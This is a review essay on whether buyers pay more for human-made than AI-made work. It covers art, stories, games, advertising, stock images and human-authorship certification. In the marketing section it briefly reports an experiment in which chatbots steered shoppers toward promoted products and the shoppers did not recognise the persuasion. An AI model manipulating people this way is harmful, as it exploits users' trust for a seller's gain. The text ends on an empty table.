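Many people consult AI even though they say they trust professionals more. Landrum and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. But in their own sample, which approximates the US adult population, 29% had never used generative AI and another 23% had tried it only once or twice. In earlier research cited by Schneiders and colleagues, 45% of participants said they were likely to use language models for legal advice. The share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law.

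These figures don't measure how much work experts lose. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and only the first would have earned a doctor money. AI can also send people to professionals. In Schneiders and colleagues' published examples, all the AI's answers suggested getting legal help. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, people were about as likely to say they would seek further medical attention after reading an AI's answer as after reading a doctor's.

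Very little of the evidence involves real money. Dietvorst and colleagues paid bonuses for accurate forecasts, and Logg and colleagues offered small bonuses or prize draws, but neither group asked people to buy advice. The medical, legal and emotional-support experiments relied mainly on ratings and on choices that cost no money.

Wheeler and colleagues asked only about hypothetical prices for AI services. The median was $10 for a single task, and 29% of answers were zero. People who trusted AI more were more likely to name a price above zero, but among those who did, greater trust was not associated with a higher price. One answer was $200,000, which suggests that not everyone treated the question as a real purchase.

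The survey had no question about what people would pay a human for the same task, so its results cannot show whether people would pay more for human workers because they trust them more (3.41 against 3.02). To measure that, researchers would need to sell the same advice from a doctor and from an AI at different prices and let patients spend their own money.

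## What buyers pay for human-made art and games

Art and games make it easier than medical or legal advice to test whether buyers value human involvement for its own sake, because people can judge for themselves how much they like a picture or a game. Researchers can show everyone the same work and change only what they say about who made it. People usually rate a work lower when they think AI made it, but in the experiments that used real money, that belief hardly changed what they paid.

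### The same picture with different labels

Horton, White and Iyengar ran six experiments between 2017 and 2023 on how people value art labeled as human-made or AI-made. They started with 28 pictures, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half AI imitations of similar styles. According to Columbia Business School, people generally could not tell them apart, so either label was plausible on any picture. In one experiment, people valued a painting 62% less when it was labeled as AI-made. At that rate, a painting valued at $150 as human work would be worth $57 as AI work.

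Nobody could buy these paintings. In at least one of the experiments, participants also read that most paintings at the gallery cost $150. That gave them a normal price, and the AI label gave them a reason to go below it.

The label affected more of the ratings when people saw both kinds of label and could compare. When each person saw only one kind, ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity barely differed, but people still gave AI-labelled pictures lower prices and lower skill ratings.

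In experiments, people rated a painting labelled human-made as more creative after seeing one labelled AI-made than after seeing another labelled human-made. Horton suggests that artists at a fair should remind visitors how much of the art on Etsy comes from algorithms. That might help them charge more, but the clearest gain in the experiments was in creativity ratings, not in prices.

When works aren't labeled as human-made or AI-made, people often like the AI ones at least as much. In an experiment reported in *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees, 2023), people who didn't know where the pictures came from chose those made by the image generator DALL·E 2 more often than those made by humans. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement) describes a similar pattern for songs.

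### Effort, authenticity and a human mind

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people may value three things in human work: the effort behind it, its authentic connection to a maker, and the feelings and intentions of a human mind. Each would help different artists. If effort matters most, a painter who spends 40 hours on a canvas can charge a premium that someone who spends a minute writing a prompt can't. If authenticity matters most, originals should keep their value better than copies. If buyers mainly want a human mind behind the work, a person who supplies the idea and leaves the rest to AI might keep much of the premium.

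For *The Algorithm Discount*, Rix, Berger and colleagues interviewed 41 people about digital news and asked 421 respondents to choose between versions of it. People valued a product less when an algorithm had made it, and their beliefs about the love and effort in the product helped explain why. People are also biased against creative work when they are told AI made it, but Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) link that bias to authenticity.

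Giving artists a larger role in making AI art may not be enough to restore its value. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026), 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings described as made by hand, with a standard AI system, or with an AI system personalised to the artist. People gave artists more credit for using personalised AI than standard AI, but they did not like the paintings more and were no more willing to call them "true art".

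Some people also object to AI art on moral grounds, and its success may not change their minds. Researchers writing in Scientific American told participants that some AI art had been exhibited, sold or praised. This did not make the art more morally acceptable to participants who had learned how AI produces it.

### Lower ratings but equal payments

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether lower ratings lead people to pay less. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author whose biography everyone read first. Half the participants learned that AI had written the story, and the other half believed that Brown had. The story broke off partway through, and participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do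 for it.

People who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on average, with the largest differences in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered about 18 cents on average, only 0.2 cents less than the other group, and were willing to do almost as much typing. Abel and Johnson can rule out an effect on offers larger than 0.18 standard deviations, so a small premium for human-made work is still possible.

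Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, those who knew that AI had written the story rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who believed Brown had written it, but they offered about as much for the ending.

By then, everyone had read enough to want to know what happened next. An AI label might do more harm in a bookshop, where it could stop people from starting the book. The offers were also private, and some people may pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them support it.

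### A market for games

Abel and Johnson had two groups read the same AI-written story, so their experiment measured the effect of a label but not whether people write better stories than AI. Conlon and Schwardmann used an experimental market to test both the label and the quality of the work.

In the first of its three studies, 296 amateurs each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game after each round. In the second study, 180 professionals from creative industries did the same. The competing AI wrote one instruction to the same coding agent and could not test or revise the result. AI wrote the code for both sides, so people and AI competed mainly on ideas.

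The amateurs also acted as buyers, and the third study added 549 people who only bought. Buyers tried each game and then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The computer then drew a random price. If the price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and played the game. Otherwise, the buyer paid nothing and played the plain version.

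This method gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose playing the better game is worth 40 cents to someone. They do best by saying 40 cents, because if they say 60 they may have to pay 50, and if they say 20 they may miss the chance to play for 30.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for amateurs' games. Amateurs' games would have needed a 27% premium for being human-made to match the AI-designed games' price. Professionals' games trailed AI-designed games by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for amateurs' games in the first study.

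Buyers in the third study found AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished than those by amateurs or professionals. This may be because AI can easily produce many ideas. AI's single instruction averaged 235 words, while a professional's instructions averaged 89 words in total and an amateur's averaged 60.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no group of human designers whose games beat the best of the AI's, although hundreds of designers might be expected to produce a few outstanding games even if their average was lower. After watching the AI design a game, amateurs and professionals made games that buyers rated as more fun and creative, but these still sold for less than the AI's.

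### What the label added in the games market

The human-made premium is how much better human games did against AI games when buyers knew who had designed each one:

(*H*₁ − *A*₁) − (*H*₀ − *A*₀)

where *H* and *A* are the average offers for human-designed and AI-designed games. The subscript 1 means that buyers knew who had designed each game, and 0 means that they didn't.

Across the studies, AI's games led by 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had made them and by 6.0 cents when they did. The premium for human-made games is the difference, 0.8 cents, which is not statistically significant. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +7 cents. The data are therefore consistent with no premium, but also with one of nearly a fifth of a human game's price, which would be roughly enough to cancel the AI's lead.

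Buyers had noticed the labels, since they could later recall the designer for 93% of the games. Jealousy of rival designers cannot explain the result in the third study, because the buyers had not designed games themselves.

Conlon and Schwardmann also told some buyers that the human designer would receive the amount they offered, and others that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. This made no detectable difference to what buyers offered, although many of Abel and Johnson's readers said they cared about writers' livelihoods.

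### Designers who expected to win

Designers predicted what a buyer would offer for their own game and for the AI's, and earned a bonus if they were close.

| | Amateurs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted offer for own game | $0.52 | $0.55 |
| Actual average offer | $0.37 | $0.35 |
| Predicted lead over AI, before seeing its idea | 9 cents | 17 cents |

Buyers who saw both amateurs' and professionals' games rated the professionals' games higher. The actual offers for amateurs and professionals came from different groups of buyers, so they don't show that amateurs made better games.

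Professionals were more overconfident than the other group. Both groups changed their minds and expected the AI to win as soon as they read its idea, before playing its game. Designers elsewhere who have not watched a current model do their kind of work may be overconfident too. If so, they will see little reason to retrain or look for other work until their clients have switched to AI.

About 88% of the designers enjoyed the job at least moderately. Before starting, amateurs would have paid an average of 41 cents, and professionals 46 cents, to design a game rather than skip the task. Those amounts include the bonus they expected to earn as well as the pleasure of designing. Work that people enjoy this much tends to attract competitors who will do it for low pay.

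### How far the games can stand for other work

The market was unfair to the AI in some ways. The AI had only one attempt, always with the same prompt, while the amateurs were selling to people just like themselves.

The result is also less surprising because the human games were made with AI, and their label described the designer as "another participant who worked with an AI". If buyers value effort or craft, a few messages to a coding agent may not count. Horton and colleagues found that people valued work made by an artist and AI together less than human work, but more than work by AI alone. An experiment with games that people had coded themselves might therefore find a larger premium.

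The designers had only three rounds of changes, whereas a studio can spend months watching players and fixing what bores them. Only 51 of the 180 professionals worked in video games, and the rest were graphic designers or content creators. The results are good evidence about who has better ideas for a small game in a few minutes, but weaker evidence about who could make a better game over a year.

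Buyers had also tried each game before making an offer, so they did not need the label to judge its quality. In a shop where people buy before they play, an AI label could lower sales because buyers expect a worse game, even if they have no preference for human work. That effect could disappear as buyers gained experience.

Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books, and about fields such as scientific research.

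### The only copy

Unlike a minute of play in a game, an art print can be kept, and its owner may value having the only copy. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. The prints' descriptions differed in how much they said AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but 21% to the value of AI-made ones. The table applies those percentages to two prints that would each sell for $50 if there were many copies.

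| | Many copies | Only copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made print | $50 | $72 | $22 |
| AI-made print | $50 | $60.50 | $10.50 |

Imas argues that AI work seems reproducible however few copies exist, because people assume the AI could always make another. In this example, the premium for human-made prints is zero when there are many copies and $11.50 when the print is unique. Imas reports the percentages without the number of bidders or a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference is.

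Earlier experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarász suggest why exclusivity matters. People offered about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it. They seem to have enjoyed having something that others could not have. They were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and because the exclusions were random, scarcity was not a sign of quality.

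A 44% gain from exclusivity can still leave an artist with less money. Selling one print for $72 earns less than selling two copies for $50 each, unless the second copy costs more than $28 to produce and sell. Exclusivity mainly helps artists whose work is hard to copy anyway, such as an oil painting, or is wanted by only one customer, such as a portrait of their children. It does little for a novelist or game designer, who earns a living by selling the same work many times.

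Sellers of AI art also try to make it scarce. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes *Augmented Intelligence*, an auction of AI art at Christie's. Most of the lots were non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership, but many included physical works such as oil paintings, ceramics and tapestries. In November 2024, a portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at another auction for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. Much of that price was probably due to the robot's fame and the novelty of the sale, so it is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for ordinary AI art. But it does show that a rare work by a famous maker doesn't have to be made by a human.

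### When buyers cannot tell who made it

Buyers who prefer human work can pay extra for it only if they can recognise it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked buyers who had seen no labels how likely it was that a person had designed each game. The average answer was 58.2% for human games and 59.3% for AI games. If a buyer would pay $10 more for a game they were certain was human-made, and the extra is proportional to how likely they think it is that a person made the game, they would pay $5.82 more for a typical human game and $5.93 more for a typical AI game. Without reliable labels, the AI's owner would earn about as much from the buyer's taste for human work as the human designer would.

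People are little better at recognizing human-made pictures. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) reports a test in which people estimated the chance that a person had made each image. Their estimates were off by about 44 percentage points on average, compared with 50 for answering 50% every time.

The blog Astral Codex Ten ran the largest test of this kind, the AI Art Turing Test, in late 2024. Its 11,123 participants saw 24 pictures by people and 26 by AI, and the median participant identified 60% of them correctly. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both made by AI.

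Chen and colleagues used the responses to study whether people tend to think humans made the pictures they like. Of the 11,123 participants, 9,152 named a favourite and also judged who had made it. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjustment for differences between people and pictures, participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures and about as large for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones.

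Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. Even among those most opposed to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those most in favour.

The link between liking a picture and believing a person made it has at least two possible explanations, with different consequences for prices. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it. If so, learning that AI made it should make them like it less and perhaps pay less. Or they may like the picture first and take its beauty as evidence that a person made it. Learning the truth would then correct their guess but need not reduce their enjoyment.

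The test cannot separate these explanations, partly because people named a favourite only after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. People were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that the poet was human for each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale. Because the ratings came first, this result fits the second explanation better, but readers may already have suspected AI while rating the poem.

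The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and they didn't pay for anything. Still, the results suggest that people who say they would never buy AI art may already have bought some.

### Why the studies disagree

Surveys can make the demand for human work look much stronger than the experiments with payments do. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72.9% of respondents would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI's. The survey had only 70 respondents, most of them students, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, before accounting for any bias in who took part. Respondents answered yes or no without naming an amount, so a yes could mean paying a penny more or paying double. The questionnaire also asked whether AI art lacks emotional depth and makes originality harder to value, which may have encouraged people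 to favour human work.

The studies also differ in what people were valuing:

| Work | Something to keep? | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | Yes | Estimated a price | AI label lowered value by 62% |
| Creative work in general | Varies | Yes or no | 72.9% would pay more for human work |
| End of a short story | No | Gave up part of a 50-cent bonus | No detectable human-made premium |
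| Computer games | No | Offered up to $1 | No detectable human-made premium |
| Art prints | Yes | Made bids | Being the only copy added 44% to human work, 21% to AI work |

Whether people have to spend real money explains at least part of the disagreement. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the people who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so, even for the same story. In a survey, people can express support for artists without spending anything.

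But money cannot be the whole explanation, because the type of work changed too. The two experiments that found no premium sold brief digital entertainment for less than a dollar, and the paintings that lost 62% of their value were not for sale. Someone who doesn't care who made a one-minute game may still care who painted the picture in their living room. The bids for prints suggest that uniqueness matters, and a painting is unique in a way a digital game usually isn't.

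Whether the buyer knows the maker may also matter. Game buyers knew only that the designer was another participant, and Conlon and Schwardmann think that familiarity with the maker might create a preference that a label does not. A name and a good reputation may not be enough, since readers who believed that an acclaimed author had written the story paid no more for its ending. But most of them probably knew the author only from the short biography they had just read. A fan who has followed a writer for years, or a customer who has met the potter, might pay more.

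If buyers are paying for uniqueness and familiarity, the premium will go mainly to artists who sell originals or have a following. An illustrator who draws uncredited pictures for advertisements has neither, and is in much the same position as the games' designers.

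## Human and AI work in marketing

Unlike the buyer of a painting, who chooses it and may care who made it, someone who sees an advertisement usually didn't choose it, doesn't pay for it and doesn't know who made it. The advertiser pays, and counts the clicks and sales. Copywriters and designers can therefore charge more than AI costs only if their advertisements sell more, or if customers react to learning who made them.

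Most of the evidence concerns the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times an advertisement appears. The conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, is closer to what advertisers want but harder to measure, because purchases are rarer.

### The same campaign with and without AI images

In July 2023 Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites, gave advertisers a free image generator. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI images with ones the same advertiser uploaded on the same day for the same campaign. The comparison covered 4,633 advertisements with about 2.5 million clicks.

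Across all campaigns, AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made images, but campaigns for more popular products may have shown AI images more often. Within the same campaign, AI images got about 7% fewer clicks than human-made ones (95% confidence interval: 19% fewer to 6% more). The AI images therefore performed roughly as well as the human-made ones, at almost no cost.

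Exner and colleagues also asked online raters whether each image looked human-made or AI-generated. If *s* is the average rating, from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI), the difference in the logarithm of clicks between an AI image and a human one that looks equally artificial is roughly

0.287 − 0.518 × *s*

AI images that looked definitely human-made got about 33% more clicks than human-made images, and those that looked definitely AI-generated got about 21% fewer. On a scale from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated), AI images got as many clicks as human-made ones at 0.55, just past "not sure". The average AI image scored 0.49.

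Exner and colleagues see this as a sign that people dislike AI content. But nobody told viewers who had made the images, and the images that looked AI-made may simply have been worse. The tool used Stable Diffusion 2, an early image generator that often garbled text. Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues report in slides for a later talk, also titled *AI in disguise*, that images from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

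AI images had no statistically significant effect on conversion rates. The estimate is an 18% rise, but the interval runs from a 5% fall to a 46% rise, so the study could have missed a large effect.

Small and inexperienced advertisers gained the most from AI. Advertisers who buy clicks to bring people to pages full of other advertisements did better with their own images than with AI-generated ones. They had probably spent years refining those images, so this is some evidence that expertise beat AI in 2023, though the model was much weaker than today's.

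### Tests on Google and Instagram

Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose compared advertisements that experts designed, expert designs that AI modified, and advertisements that AI created from scratch. According to Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), AI's own advertisements got up to 19% more clicks than the experts', but modifying the experts' designs brought no significant gain. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that AI had to fit new backgrounds or faces into an existing layout, and people found the results less realistic. The experiment didn't test AI advertisements edited by a designer.

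Daviet and Nishimura went further by also automating the choice of images. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes their test on Instagram for an outdoor-activities company. One AI model generated background images, and *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* explains that two others predicted which would perform well and which would suit the brand.

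The table compares click-through rates in the three studies. The Google figures come from *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising software.

| Test | Human | AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboola, all campaigns pooled | 0.65% | 0.76% | 17% |
| Google, beauty products | 3.73% | 4.44% | 19% |
| Instagram, first test | 0.65% | 0.98% | 51% |
| Instagram, 18 months later | 3.24% | 3.38% | 4% |

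In the first Instagram test, an AI system that aimed only for attractive images reached 0.78%. More than half of the full system's lead over the designer therefore came from choosing images better. Click data determined much of that choice, though it may look like a matter of judgement. People still checked that the images met the brand's standards.

The AI's lead had almost vanished 18 months later, when the company tested the AI images against its latest human-designed campaign without retraining the system. The first test also involved only one professional designer, and a more skilled one might have done better.

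Small tests like these depend heavily on which advertisements the researchers pick. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) report in *The power of generative marketing* that AI images got up to 50% more clicks than a human-made one, but the 50% figure is AI's best result. The Google test had only about 4,000 clicks, spread over ten versions. Platforms also use algorithms to decide who sees an advertisement, so one version can get more clicks because it reached a more interested audience.

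### When customers know that AI is involved

Labelling advertisements as AI work can cancel their lead over human ones in click-through rate. In the Google test, labelled advertisements had a rate of 2.56%. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* presents this as a 31.5% fall caused by telling people about AI, but The Decoder reports that the comparison was with unlabelled human advertisements. The labelled rate was about 42% lower than the 4.44% for unlabelled AI advertisements. The 42% figure is rough, because some of the labelled advertisements were human designs that AI had modified.

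In *Machines vs. Humans*, a study from before generative AI, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put their sales slightly below those of inexperienced workers.

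Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it knew less, although the calls were highly structured. The penalty for disclosure was smaller among customers who had used AI before, so it may have shrunk now that so many people have used it.

A label can also make human work more attractive. MIT Sloan describes a 2023 experiment in which people rated advertising and campaign copy by professionals and by GPT-4. They preferred the AI's copy when they didn't know the source. Learning the source raised their opinion of the professionals' work but didn't lower their opinion of the AI's. If buyers behave like this, a "human-made" label would help sellers more than an "AI" label would hurt them. The Google test, which measured clicks rather than opinions, suggests the reverse.

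In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), a laboratory study, people chose AI's advertisements over human experts' 59.1% of the time. AI did 21.2 percentage points worse among people who correctly identified its work, but 29.4% of participants chose an AI advertisement even though they recognized it as AI-made. Some people may have disliked an advertisement first and then guessed that AI made it, just as people tend to assume that a person made the pictures they like.

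Chatbots can also sell to people who know they are talking to one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which AI steered shoppers towards certain products. Some shoppers read a warning that the chatbot would promote products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them, but this did not seem to be enough for them to recognise the persuasion. Shoppers the chatbot had persuaded were as likely to stand by their choices as those it had not tried to persuade. This doesn't contradict the sales-call result, because a warning about a chatbot's aims is different from learning that a caller is a machine. But it suggests that customers' knowledge that they are dealing with AI protects human salespeople less when the customers have chosen to use it.

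### A marketplace that let in AI images

Many marketers buy stock images, which are ready-made photographs and illustrations for websites and brochures. They choose each image themselves so, unlike an advertisement's audience, they can act on a preference for human work.

In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It continued to ban them in pictures of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names. Changes in the brand markets indicate what would have happened elsewhere without AI. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates:

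| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

If a market would have had 100 sales without the new policy, it now has 182, with 72 for images made without AI and 110 for AI images. AI images therefore replaced 28 sales of human work and added 82 new ones. Average sales per artist hardly changed among those still working without AI, because the number of these artists fell by about the same proportion as their total sales. The losses fell mainly on artists who gave up or switched to AI.

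Many artists who sold images made without AI left before the policy took effect. Goldberg and Lam found that their number fell by about 16% relative to the brand markets in the six months after the announcement.

The marketplace charges the same price for every image. On a plan that costs $30 for ten images, an artist earns about $1 for each one a buyer uses. Human artists could not raise or lower their prices, and buyers who preferred human work paid nothing extra for it. Buyers could also see the labels and filter their searches for AI images, yet human artists still lost more than a quarter of their sales. A strong preference for human work would have prevented that loss. Buyers may still have had a weak preference, which could have been outweighed by having so many more AI images to choose from.

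Goldberg and Lam estimate that output of images made without AI fell by about 17% in markets that mainly show people, where sellers need written permission from the person pictured, and 23% in others. Artists also moved into niches. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found similar patterns on Pixiv, a site for illustrators. Those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did, and illustrators with more exposure to AI branched out into a wider range of subjects.

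Buyers probably benefited, since they chose AI images when human ones cost the same, but it is harder to tell how much. Goldberg estimates that quality rose by 10%, but the measure relies partly on a model that predicts sales from what buyers liked before AI. In the 2026 estimates, AI images are heavily concentrated in similar styles and subjects, which could limit their value, although Goldberg had told Waikar in 2025 that they were "not just copies of one another" (*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

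The sales figures also have limits. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, so a popular picture counts once no matter how many times it sold. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so they may have used more of their allowance without spending more. If human artists moved from ordinary pictures to brand pictures, a category that AI images could not enter, the comparison would exaggerate their losses.

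### Brands that promise human work

Some brands advertise that they avoid AI. The soap brand Dove pledged in 2024 never to use AI to represent real women in its advertisements, and the clothing brand Aerie promised in 2025 not to use AI-generated bodies or people. Both promises concern who appears in the pictures, so a company could keep either one and still use AI to write its slogans. They therefore protect models and photographers more than copywriters.

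If a brand's sales rise after such a promise, the cause might be the publicity or a popular new product. To measure the promise's effect, a brand would have to show the same advertisement with and without the promise to randomly chosen people and count their purchases. The Google test didn't measure this, because it labelled AI's work but not the experts'. Based on its figures, a human-made label would need to raise clicks on the experts' advertisements by 19% for them to match AI's unlabelled ones.

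Human advertisements would need no such boost if AI advertisements had to carry a visible label, because labelled AI advertisements did worse than the experts' in that test. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, cites European Union rules on marking AI-generated content. Marks that only software can read would not affect clicks this way.

Brands could instead promise to pay artists. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, found that people choosing among T-shirts with AI-generated designs said they would pay much more if artists whose work had contributed to the designs received a royalty. But nobody had to buy a T-shirt. Buyers in the games market, who spent real money, did not offer detectably more when the money would go to the designer. Buyers would also have to believe the promise. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative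 AI*, argues that if audiences value human work, credible evidence of origin becomes economically important.

### What a better advertisement is worth

Even a designer who beats AI may not be worth hiring for a small campaign. The average advertisement in the Taboola data appeared about 54,000 times and got 380 clicks. If each click is worth $1 to the advertiser, a designer whose image gets 20% more clicks than AI's adds $76. At the same click-through rate, an advertisement that appears 50 million times gets about 355,000 clicks, and the same 20% gain is worth $71,000. Designers are therefore likely to keep large campaigns longest. But large campaigns also produce the most data for a system like Daviet and Nishimura's to learn from, so designers may eventually lose that work too.

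AI also changes how many people it takes to make advertisements. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with another person or an AI agent, and they made 11,138 advertisements for a think tank. The 1,258 people in human–AI teams made 7,266 of them, according to *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), or about 5.8 each, compared with 3.7 for people who worked with another person. If advertisers wanted the same number of advertisements and accepted the same quality, they would need about 36% fewer people with AI agents.

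But advertisers may want more advertisements when they are cheap to make. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer, where AI marketing content worked mainly by getting more customers to buy. This is consistent with AI being able to personalise messages for far more customers than a company's staff could write for. Such messages don't take work away from copywriters if the company would never have paid a person to write them. However, more content doesn't always help. A test of product titles in Google advertisements found no significant change in sales.

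These experiments measured clicks, sales and output, not pay. Freelance writers and designers lost some work after generative AI arrived, and stock-image artists lost sales, but neither result covers salaried agency staff. The evidence on strategists is even weaker, because click experiments begin only after strategists have decided which customers to pursue and what the brand should stand for.

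## Certifying that a person did the work

People are poor at telling human work from AI work, so anyone who wants to charge extra for human work needs some other proof of who made it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the general problem, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and as they leave the market the average car gets worse.

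### What a certificate is worth

Suppose buyers value a human-made work at $100 and an AI-made one at $60, and half the works on sale are human-made. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $80. Someone whose work costs $90 to make will leave the market, even though a buyer who knew a person made it would have paid $100.

With a perfectly reliable certificate, that person could charge $100 instead of $80, so the certificate is worth up to $20. As more human makers get certificates, a larger share of the uncertified work is AI-made, so its price falls towards $60. If certificates cost $30, human makers could end up with $70 each after paying for one. That is less than the $80 they earned before certificates existed, but anyone who stopped paying would get only $60.

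Real checks make mistakes. If all AI makers apply and one in five passes, there are 10 certified AI works for every 50 certified human ones, and the certified price is

(50 × $100 + 10 × $60) ÷ 60 = $93

The maker with costs of $90 can still stay in business. But the same check becomes less useful as AI work becomes more common:

| Human share of all works | Price with no certificates | Certified price if one in five AI works passes | Highest AI pass rate that keeps the certified price at $90 |
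|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 | $93 | 1 in 3 |
| 25% | $70 | $85 | 1 in 9 |
| 10% | $64 | $74 | 1 in 27 |

All of this assumes that buyers value human work more than AI work. The experiments in which people spent real money on stories and games detected no such preference. Without that preference, a certificate of human authorship is worth nothing unless buyers treat it as a sign of quality.

### Undisclosed AI in the book market

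Amazon's self-published novels resemble the market in this example. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 of these novels, published between January 2023 and March 2026. None disclosed whether it contained AI text. The software detected substantial AI text (more than a quarter of the book) in 20% of the novels, which accounted for 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue. The 62.9% with no detected AI text accounted for 71.7% of copies sold and 72.5% of revenue. These shares imply that novels with substantial AI text sold for only about 8% less per copy, on average, than those with no detected AI text.

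Among books with no detected AI text, those launched in 2025 also earned less on average than those launched in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and average revenue rose by 35%. Akerlof's problem could cause this pattern, but so could more books competing for the same readers. Certificates would help with that competition only if readers cared who wrote the books.

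In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. For books about generative AI, the share was 35.1%, though that was only 13 reviews. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. A certificate might therefore also help human authors answer a false accusation.

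### How the schemes work

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, started its Human Authored mark in January 2025. At first only members could use it, but it is now open to any author with a book published in the US. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, members pay nothing, while others pay $10 a title and must prove their identity. Authors sign a licence agreement promising that the text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI writing. They may use a spelling checker but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. Brainstorming with AI is allowed "only at a very high level", and using it to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the scheme.

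The Guild limits how many titles an author can register in a year and lists every certified book in a public database, so that readers can report false claims. It doesn't check manuscripts. An author who lies breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be committing consumer fraud.

Britain's Society of Authors launched a Human Authored scheme in March 2026, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. The three organisations are partners, but their rules differ. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* permits AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and any other use that doesn't generate text. An author who had AI outline a plot and then wrote every sentence could use the Canadian label, but might go against the spirit of the American one.

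Books by People, a British company, works with publishers instead of authors. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* explains that a publisher joins and registers its titles, and the company reviews each manuscript's history, a "signature analysis" of the text, and accounts of how the book was written. *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), adds that both people and software carry out the review. The UK's Intellectual Property Office has registered the company's mark and approved its rules, but doesn't check any books itself.

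| Scheme | Who may apply | What the organiser relies on | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
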